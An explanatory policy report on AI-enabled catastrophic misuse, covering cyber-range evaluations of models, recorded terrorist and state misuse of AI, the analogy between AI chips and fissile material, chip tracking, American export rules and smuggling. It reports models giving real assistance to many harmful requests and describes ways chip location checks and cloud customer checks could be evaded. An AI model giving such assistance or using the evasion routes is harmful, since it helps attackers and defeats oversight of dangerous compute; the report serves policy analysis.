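Cyberattacks require much less of the manual skill that limits biological attacks. A model can write code, run it, read the error and try again without any lab work, so knowledge is easier to turn into an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues fear attacks on power grids and water systems, which often run on old software that their operators cannot easily update. They argue that only states and highly skilled hackers can currently mount operations like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, and that AI could give more people this ability.

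Testers can give a model a practice network, known as a cyber range, and measure how far it gets through a chain of attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did this in 2026 with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5, as Adam Hadley reports in CTC Sentinel (2026). The steps are not equally hard, so these figures are not success rates, and a practice network may lack the alert defenders and unusual equipment of a real power station. But Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, so anyone with enough chips can now run a model that gets about halfway along such a path.

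OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach it. The premise that AI can replace scarce experts is therefore much better supported for hacking than for biological weapons.

### Recorded misuse

Terrorists already use AI for more than propaganda. The most detailed account is Antonia Juelich's study at the University of Cambridge, based on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant movement. Both of Boko Haram's main factions used AI to plan attacks, maintain weapons, protect their communications and review missions afterwards, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. ADF Magazine reports that the factions set up specialised AI units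 and that Islamic State members came to train them in person.

Bergen notes that none of this involved research or planning for weapons of mass destruction, but some interviewees were open to using such weapons. They had last been involved with the groups in 2024, so their accounts concern older models. Former fighters' recollections also cannot establish how much AI improved their attacks. The study does weaken the assumption that militants in a poor region will be slow to adopt AI.

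Tech Against Terrorism, the nonprofit that Hadley directs, counts more than 30 cases in which AI gave operational help in a real plot or attack. These cases are linked to more than 70 deaths, though AI did not necessarily cause them. A fuller description published by the Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention body, shows that the count covers mass violence in general as well as terrorism.

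The same organisation sent almost 2,500 harmful requests to 27 models and compared the answers with what an automated web search could find. About a third of the answers gave real assistance. Hadley writes that fifteen models produced at least one answer on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public sources. That category includes ordinary bombs, and graders read the answers but nobody tried to use them, so the results are better evidence about help with conventional attacks than about pandemics.

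Most of the known misuse of AI by pariah states is hacking and fraud. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hackers linked to North Korea and Iran had used OpenAI's models to research targets, write code and draft deceptive emails. OpenAI closed their accounts. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Koreans had used Claude to win and keep remote jobs at American companies, earning money for their government. It also described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment. North Korea had already stolen billions through hacking before these tools worked well, so AI seems to have reduced the effort needed for crimes it was already committing.

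No one is publicly known to have used AI to carry out a mass-casualty attack with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or by hacking critical infrastructure. Terrorists have usually killed by simpler means. Omar Mateen shot 49 people dead in an Orlando nightclub in 2016, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed. The Islamic State never managed to develop an effective chemical weapon, even when it ruled more people than live in New York City.

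But a few quiet years are weak evidence about biological attacks. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history. They are so rare that AI could double the rate and the record might not show the change for many years.

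## How far are AI chips like fissile material?

Hendrycks and colleagues write that the goal of compute security is "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Governments have decades of practice at controlling uranium, but that experience only helps if chips share the features that make uranium controllable, and they do share some.

### How states control fissile material

Highly enriched uranium and plutonium are both hard to make. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and power stations typically use fuel with about 4 per cent. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 per cent upwards, and enriching it that far usually takes a plant full of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors, but someone has to separate it chemically from intensely radioactive spent fuel. Uranium ore is fairly common, but the plants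 needed to enrich uranium or separate plutonium are scarce. A terrorist group is very unlikely to build one, so it would have to steal or buy the finished material.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use. Its method is bookkeeping backed by inspection. The operator of a plant records everything that enters and leaves each area, measures the stock from time to time, and calculates how much is missing:

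material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

In a plant that processes powders and liquids, the gap between recorded and measured material is rarely zero, because every measurement has some error. Inspectors therefore check whether the gap is larger than measurement error can explain, and a thief who takes a little at a time may stay below that limit. Accounting is simpler where the material comes in separate items that inspectors can count and identify, such as the fuel assemblies in most reactors. Chips also come in whole units and can carry serial numbers, so a chip inspector would have to worry about false records and hidden chips but not about measurement error.

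The agency also has to decide how much missing material matters. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses during production. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, which would need further enrichment, it is 75 kg of uranium-235.

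*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) corrects the common belief that these figures are the minimum needed to build a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted the lower number, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which it could hardly afford. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an older proposal to cut the values for weapons-usable plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight.

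Timing matters as well as quantity. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days. Spent fuel would take one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. The detection goals published by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, are one month for fresh weapons-usable material, three months for the same material in spent fuel, and a year for the rest. Inspectors could therefore meet the one-month goal and still discover that metal was missing only after it had been made into bomb components.

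In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). This work depends on access to nuclear sites. The IAEA (2025) reported that on 30 July, some weeks after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, it reminded Iran that a check of its highly enriched uranium was overdue.

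### The suppliers' clubs

Alongside inspections of what a state already has, governments use export controls to limit what it can buy. The main forum for nuclear export controls is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which grew out of India's first nuclear test in 1974. The plutonium for that test came from a reactor that Canada had supplied, which used heavy water from the United States. Seven supplier countries began meeting in London the next year, and the group now has 48 member governments, according to Reitmann's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025).

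The group keeps two lists. The first covers nuclear material and equipment made specially for the nuclear industry. A buyer must promise not to use these goods for explosives and must protect them physically, and a state without nuclear weapons must also accept IAEA safeguards on its whole nuclear programme. The second list covers goods with ordinary industrial uses, such as certain valves, pumps and lasers. The group added it in 1992 after discovering that Iraq had diverted such imports to a secret weapons programme. For these goods, officials ask whether the item suits the stated purpose, whether the buyer has taken part in covert purchasing before, and whether the buyer's country can stop the goods from being passed on. Governments can also refuse to export goods on neither list if they suspect a weapons programme.

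The group has no inspectors and its rules are not legally binding. Each government issues its own licences and tells the others which it has refused, so that a buyer turned down by one country cannot simply try another. Reitmann says members now share less of this information because some of them see each other as rivals. Members have also made exceptions to the rules for political reasons. In 2008, at American urging, they exempted India from the requirement to put its whole nuclear programme under safeguards.

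The Australia Group does similar work for chemical and biological weapons. Its members require export licences for 89 chemicals used to make chemical weapons and for specified pathogens and equipment, according to *Australia Group Secretariat*, a page from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT). The group is informal and has no charter, but *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) describes its lists as de facto international standards.

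AI chips have more in common with the pumps and precursor chemicals on export control lists than with plutonium. Most buyers are legitimate, so export officials have to decide which ones to trust. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also considers dropping items that have become too common to control, as any given model of chip is likely to become.

### The case for the comparison

Hendrycks and colleagues' first main claim is that governments can control chips in a way they cannot control algorithms or data, because chips are physical objects that are very hard to manufacture. Even critics of the comparison accept that production is concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes most cutting-edge chips using machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and Nvidia dominates chip design. A terrorist group is no more able to build a chip factory than a uranium enrichment plant.

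The second claim is that computing power largely determines what an AI model can do. The paper cites a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used for a model and its score on standard tests, and says the relationship has held across fifteen orders of magnitude. It infers from this that export controls on chips "substantially limit the capabilities of rogue actors".

That inference needs another step, because the correlation concerns the computing power used to train a model, and a terrorist may only want to run one. The correlation is good evidence that a group with few chips cannot train a leading model from scratch, but it does not show what the group could do with a leading model that someone else had trained.

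The paper also compares computing power to the amount of fissile material in a bomb, which affects the size of the explosion. But a bomb needs a minimum amount of material to explode. Chips have no such sharp threshold, because a developer with half as many can, within limits, train the same model in about twice the time.

### Property by property

| Property | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
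| Scarcity | Few states can enrich uranium or separate plutonium | Few firms can make the best chips, but they sell them in large numbers |
| Detectability | Gives off radiation and leaves traces that inspectors can sample | Large data centres are conspicuous; a few servers are not |
| Civilian volume | Weapons-usable material has few civilian uses | Civilian use is the main use |
| Substitutes | None for a nuclear explosion | Older chips, rented computing time, more efficient software |
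| Ageing | Remains usable far longer than any government plans for | Newer chips overtake it within years, but it may still work |
| Copying the end product | Every bomb needs more material | Copying a trained model costs almost nothing |

The difference in civilian use causes inspectors the most trouble. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that a power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. The United States has relied on this distinction in nuclear agreements with nearly 50 countries. AI has no such dividing line, since the model that helps a chemist design a drug might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Finding a thousand chips is less alarming to an inspector than finding 25 kg of undeclared highly enriched uranium, because the chips may belong to an ordinary company.

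Civilian demand also makes control more expensive. According to Reitmann, only about 2 per cent of the European Union's exports fell under any export controls in 2022, and governments refused 0.04 per cent. A register of every high-end AI chip would cover the main product of a very large industry.

A group that cannot buy new AI chips falls further behind the leading developers every year, whereas stolen plutonium is just as dangerous a decade later. This difference helps chip controls less than it seems to, because a terrorist does not need to keep up with the leading developers. If some future model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, an old chip that runs it slowly may be good enough.

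Chips have one advantage over uranium, which is that people can design controls into them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that, besides reporting its location, a chip could stop working unless its maker renewed its licence.

### Training a model and running one

Suppose a group wants to train a model using 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. An H100, an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume that the group gets 40 per cent of that speed. With 1,000 chips the training takes

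10²⁵ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days.

At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $30 million. Aum Shinrikyo could have paid that, but it would also have needed to buy the chips without attracting attention, house and power them for most of a year, and recruit people able to train a large model. A training run ten times larger would take the same chips nearly eight years.

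Now suppose the group has stolen a model with one trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits, or one byte. The file takes up 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. A standard H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and a typical server holds eight of them, for a total of 640 gigabytes. The weights therefore need two servers, which together have 1,280 gigabytes and leave some room for the text the model is working on. Storing each weight in 4 bits would halve the file and let it fit on one server, usually with some loss of quality.

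The two servers contain 16 chips, which would cost $480,000 at the same price per chip and take about 50 years to do the training run in the first example. The servers together draw roughly 20 kilowatts and would fit in a small room, so they would not show up in the satellite images that Hendrycks and colleagues want to use to find undeclared data centres.

Chip control therefore limits who can train a model far more than who can run one. It still somewhat limits running models, because the number of chips determines how many copies can run at once. Two servers might be enough for a plot that needs one copy of a model for advice, but not for a hacking campaign that needs thousands of AI agents.

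This also makes it hard to set a significant quantity for chips. About 800 H100s could complete the training run within a year, while 16 could run the stolen model. If a country had one million H100s and its records accounted for 99.9 per cent of them, the missing 1,000 could complete the training run in 290 days or run 62 copies of the stolen model. The number of chips needed for a given ability also falls as software improves, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics.

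### Critics of the nuclear model

Afina and Lewis (2023) complained in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the comparison was distorting the debate over regulation. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn object more fully in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. They think chips fail this test because smugglers already move them, Chinese firms may in time learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. They add that even a crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. In their view, export controls can buy time but cannot stop the technology from spreading.

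Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, reach a similar conclusion in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly but partly enforceable, because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around. They see no equivalent for AI and expect determined rivals, especially states, to match the leading models within months. They also call AI nonproliferation brittle, because one breakthrough that made training much cheaper could undo it.

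Advanced chips are a physical bottleneck for training, though they are harder to contain than uranium, so "no equivalent" is too strong there. The critics are largely right about running a model that is already in circulation. Their argument is also more convincing for states than for terrorists. China may eventually replace Taiwanese chips with its own, but a sect cannot, and it would benefit from China's success only if somebody sold it the chips or the finished models.

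Critics propose alternatives that may well suit governments and companies, but a group planning mass murder will not sign up to them. Klyman and Piliero prefer agreements about conduct, such as the 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal intellectual property by hacking. Horowitz and Kahn point to standards bodies like those for aviation and telecommunications.

Defenders of the nuclear comparison have mostly not answered the objection about copying. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and finds the comparison useful even where the technologies differ, partly because it shows which policies would fail for AI. That is a good reason to study the nuclear record, but it doesn't show that chips can be controlled. The writer Sebastian Mallaby has called for an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation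 Treaty in a *Foreign Affairs* article, quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*.

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, mainly because most of the others weighed the drawbacks and decided against them, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Hendrycks and colleagues credit export controls with helping to make catastrophes from weapons of mass destruction rare, but if Asterisk's account is right, denying states materials explains less of their restraint than the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues suggests. Denial may have done more to stop terrorists. Aum Shinrikyo wanted a nuclear weapon and had money to spend on one, but it never obtained the material.

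## Can AI chips be tracked and kept from smugglers?

A register of AI chips would have to follow each chip from manufacture to disposal, including every sale and move. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that sellers of high-end chips apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record might not need a licence if they report every resale or move. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which already licenses exports of sensitive goods, would run the system.

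### Counting the chips

Inspectors can compare records with the chips they find on site. If a firm in Singapore bought chips under a valid licence and secretly sent them on to China, an officer who visited its data centre would count fewer chips than the records list. Between visits, Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on cameras that reveal tampering, of the kind nuclear inspectors already use. Cameras can show whether servers leave a building, but not whether someone has removed the chips from a server that stays. Inspectors would also confirm that owners had disposed of chips they reported as broken or obsolete, because an owner could otherwise write off working chips and sell them.

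The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power, suggests that counting chips on site can reveal when some are missing. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, cites press reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023. Nvidia found about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000, or 37 per cent, unaccounted for. The gap does not prove that the missing chips went to China, and Epoch AI allows that possibly none did.

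A gap that large is easy to detect. If 37 per cent of a company's servers were missing, an inspector who looked for ten chosen at random from the records would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Small thefts are much harder to catch. If two of a site's 12,500 servers are missing, an inspector who looks for 125, also chosen at random, has only about a 2 per cent chance of noticing.

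Inspectors could count every chip, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few inspectors. According to a figure cited in Congress, 11 American export control officers are posted abroad. If each made 100 visits a year, they would make 1,100 in total, and those visits would also have to cover controlled goods other than chips.

### Timing a signal

A chip could make the inspectors' job easier by proving roughly where it is. The method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the landmark times the round trip. The chip can be no further away than

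*d* = *v* × *t* ÷ 2,

where *v* is the speed of the signal and *t* is the time it takes to go there and back. Light covers about 300,000 km a second in empty space, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which brings the limit down to about 1,000 km. The larger figure is the safer one to use, because a cheat might send the signal part of the way by radio.

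Hainan, the nearest part of China to Kuala Lumpur, is about 1,900 km away, so a chip that replies to a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds cannot be in China. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make the reply travel faster than light.

With several landmarks, the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, which they consider enough to identify the country. That may not be enough near a border. For example, only a narrow strait separates Singapore from Malaysia, and 0.2 milliseconds of extra delay in the network equipment has the same effect as another 20 km of fibre.

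The method also has to withstand cheating. Anyone who extracted the secret key from a smuggled chip could put the key in a machine in Kuala Lumpur, which would then answer in the chip's place. A smuggler could also keep the chip offline. The authorities would know from the missing reply that something was wrong, but not where the chip had gone. Even a genuine reply gives the chip's location without identifying its user, who may be on another continent.

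Engineers have already demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100, according to the Heritage Foundation commentary *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), so the basic technique works on a chip that companies already own. However, passing a test with a cooperative owner is much easier than withstanding a smuggler who has months to attack the system.

### The Chip Security Act

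The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make location checks compulsory. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require that covered chips have a location mechanism before they are exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to use technology feasible at enactment. Chipmakers would also have to report possible diversion, and the department would study further security methods, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

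Lawmakers in both parties support the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). In mid-July it was expected to be included in the Senate's annual defence bill, according to a news report that Senator Banks's office reproduced in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The chip bill had not yet become law, and the contents of the defence bill were still changing.

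The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks would let the United States sell more chips. Without them, it says, BIS must either restrict exports broadly and push buyers towards Chinese suppliers, or approve more sales and accept more smuggling. This is a good argument for checking large shipments to countries where smuggling is common. It is weaker for chips already abroad, because smugglers won't voluntarily install the new feature.

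### Locks inside the chip

Under the licence renewal that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, the manufacturer or another trusted authority would issue each chip a digital permit that expires after a set time. The chip would check that the permit was genuine and shut down if no new one arrived. A smuggled chip kept offline to avoid location checks would therefore stop working once its permit expired. Apple disables stolen iPhones in a similar way.

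Networking limits would allow a chip to connect only to chips on an approved list. A smuggler who collected chips from many sources could not easily join them into a training cluster. A separate setting could allow a chip to run models but not train them. Seals and motion sensors could reveal that someone had opened or moved the hardware.

Firmware updates could build on security functions that chips such as the H100 already have. But the owner has to install the update, and a flaw in the firmware could let an expert switch the lock off. A stolen signing key would be worse, because the thief could issue valid permits. Foreign buyers may also hesitate to depend on chips that an American company can disable. Hendrycks and colleagues aim only to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, and they expect protection to improve as owners replace old chips with more secure ones.

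### American rules from 2022 to 2026

The legal controls are more developed than the technical ones. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the restrictions in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new rules required a licence even for chips delivered to China-based companies in a third country. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) that guidance from June 2026 confirmed that the requirement depends on where a company is headquartered, wherever in the world the chips are delivered.

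In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries, and also covered exports of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It later loosened its policy on China as well, and in January 2026 BIS began reviewing, case by case, applications to sell China chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200.

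These rules left a large gap. A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in another country, without smuggling anything. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, partly because data centres there were serving Chinese customers.

### The rule of November 2026

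To close this gap, BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The public can still comment on an interim final rule after it takes effect. The official text uses "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because a presidential order changed the government's terminology.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the data centre will provide significant computing power to a company based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based in one of those places. A data centre that takes on such a customer after installing the chips must also get a licence. One that was already serving such customers has 90 days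 to get a licence, or it may lose access to future exports.

A significant amount means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000. The threshold is therefore

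12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips,

which agrees with a TechCrunch estimate repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Newer chips are faster, so fewer of them would reach it. On the assumptions used earlier for training, 750 H100s would need about 13 months to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations. The limit applies across data centres that are linked and share work, which prevents an operator from splitting one large cluster into several small ones on paper. Unconnected data centres may each stay below it.

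Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), they must obtain and keep records of the data centre's know-your-customer (KYC) checks, including whether people or companies in the restricted countries own its customers, directly or indirectly. If the data centre refuses to share this information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping anything. Suppliers may also have to ask about their customers' customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), since a customer may be renting on behalf of someone else.

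Separately, anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, because the government considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller files a monthly report giving the product, quantity, destination, end users and parent companies. These reports are the closest the rule comes to the register that Hendrycks and colleagues want. But National Law Review's list of the required details does not include serial numbers, so the reports would show how many chips went to a site without identifying each one.

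The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and with it the control on exporting weights. It excludes computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show an online shopper, if the company relying on the exclusion files a notice with BIS. An operator could misuse the exclusion by renting chips for a recommender system and then using them for something else.

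Its legal basis is uncertain. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the government's claims about past arrangements contestable.

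BIS has also, unusually, announced that others wrote the rule. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. Enforcement will still depend heavily on BIS and its small overseas staff.

### How many chips get through?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's total computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. It corresponds to about 466,000 actual chips, because the unit measures performance and one newer chip can count as more than two H100s.

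Epoch AI reached this estimate in two ways. For the first, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling. For the last and hardest adjustment, it assumed that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling is detected, with a middle value of 25 per cent based partly on research on tax evasion. This method gives a central estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

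The second method starts from the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which gave a total of about 700,000 chips. Epoch AI borrowed part of this method from CNAS, a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese websites and inferred a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but warned that the sellers' figures were probably unreliable.

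The two results are close, but both depend on guesses about hidden activity. Averaging them gives a narrower range than either method alone, so the combined estimate looks more certain than it is. Trade statistics offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

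A few large cases dominate the public record:

| Alleged case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Li Ming | about 5,600 | about 5,600 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| A college student | 6 | about 2 |

The first two account for almost 90 per cent of the total in Epoch AI's list. In the Supermicro case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment through a front company that had no room to store or use it all. A visit there might have exposed the scheme. The indictment identifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025, and much of the case remains unproven.

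The case against Hao Global, which prosecutors pursued in Operation Gatekeeper, is smaller but better established. The company's plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. Those chips would be enough to train a fairly large model, but they are less than 0.3 per cent of Epoch AI's central estimate.

Export controls may still be useful despite these figures. Smugglers have to pay brokers and risk prison, and Chinese companies might have bought far more chips in an open market. But controls that let through hundreds of thousands of chips are much looser than the accounting that governments expect for enriched uranium.

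### Small buyers

Nearly all of these rules and cases concern China, which is outside the proposal's definition of a rogue actor. The November rule cites weapons of mass destruction as a reason for control, along with conventional weapons, spying, hacking and disinformation. But it is designed to stop companies from getting computing power in bulk, and a terrorist group may not need much.

The 16 chips that could run a stolen model have a combined TPP of about 256,000, roughly 2 per cent of the threshold. A buyer that small would also escape most private scrutiny. Epoch AI describes a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company that was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff. An order for two servers, worth perhaps half a million dollars, would be much less likely to prompt a visit.

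Such a group might not have to smuggle anything. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that before the November rule, American law required a licence for shipments to about 40 countries, and to companies anywhere that had their headquarters in a restricted country. The rule adds five countries. A front company in much of Europe could still buy two servers without a licence if nobody discovered who was behind it. The fuller register that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would record the purchase, which might help the police if they already suspected the buyer. But a university department or a small software firm might ordinarily buy two servers, so the record alone would give the police little reason to investigate.

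Renting would be easier still. At an assumed price of $3 an hour for each chip, 16 chips would cost about $35,000 a month, and the group would have no hardware to hide. The main defence would be the cloud provider's KYC checks. A provider can verify a customer's identity, find out who owns the company, compare the names with sanctions lists and look for suspicious payments. Banks run similar checks to detect money laundering, but criminals still get past them with shell companies and borrowed identities.

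The November rule is narrower than a counterterrorism check would be, because it covers only whether someone in an embargoed country owns or controls the customer. A militant cell operating through a company in an unrestricted country could truthfully deny this. To catch such a cell, providers would need to verify small customers as carefully as large ones and have better intelligence about whom to refuse.

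Watching how customers use rented chips could help, but it has limits. Long periods of heavy use by many connected chips may suggest training, while running a stolen model for a few people looks much like running any other model. Some providers also offer confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's data while the chip is working on it so that even the provider cannot read it. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this, but it would also hide a stolen model from the provider.

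KYC records are useful to governments even when providers don't refuse any customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without these records, the United States cannot know how Chinese companies use rented computing power or get around the rules. Similar records could help investigators trace an attack afterwards, although that would be of little help if the attack caused a pandemic.

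### Pariah states

Chip controls are better suited to Iran and North Korea. A government would need hundreds or thousands of chips to train its own model. Both countries are on the November rule's list, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had already warned in May 2025 that training models for companies from embargoed countries could be a sign of work on weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A data centre operator who ignored that warning risked losing access to American technology.

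There is little public evidence of how many chips Iran, Russia and North Korea have obtained. Epoch AI's list contains no shipments to them, but Epoch AI compiled it to measure smuggling to China, so the absence of shipments is weak evidence that they received none. The routes that supply China could also supply them. A North Korean buyer could approach a broker in China, where local law does not prohibit selling controlled chips. One vendor there told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. Those 2,000 chips could complete the 10²⁵-operation training run in about five months.

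## What does the A.Q. Khan network teach about trafficking?

Between the mid-1980s and 2003, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan and a group of mostly European businessmen sold nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They sold equipment, which resembles AI chips in some ways, and digital designs, which resemble model weights. Their history therefore gives some idea of how an illicit trade in chips or weights might work, and how long governments might take to stop it.

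### From buyer to seller

In the early 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in high-speed centrifuges. He translated some of the documents for a new centrifuge. Gordon Corera's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006) recounts that Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help, then went home in 1975 with the designs and the names of the companies that made each part. His agents took the drawings to those companies and asked for prices. Pakistan's buyers often paid up to 50 per cent above the market rate, according to Fitzpatrick's *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (2007), which draws on a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies.

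None of this was very secret. The Washington Post named Khan in 1979, as Mian (2007) notes in *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*. By the late 1980s Pakistan could build a bomb, and Khan's suppliers were looking for new customers.

The first known major sale took place in a Dubai hotel in 1987, when Iranian officials paid about $3 million for centrifuge designs. Khan was not there and received less than a quarter of the money, so Corera thinks the businessmen largely drove the deal. Iran struggled to build centrifuges from the drawings and came back in the 1990s for finished machines. According to the Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004), Khan's chief organiser in Dubai, B.S.A. Tahir, said that Iran paid about $3 million in cash, brought in two briefcases, for two containers of used centrifuges.

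Khan gave North Korea centrifuge technology in exchange for missile technology. He also made Iraq an offer in 1990, but the Iraqis suspected a trap by Western intelligence.

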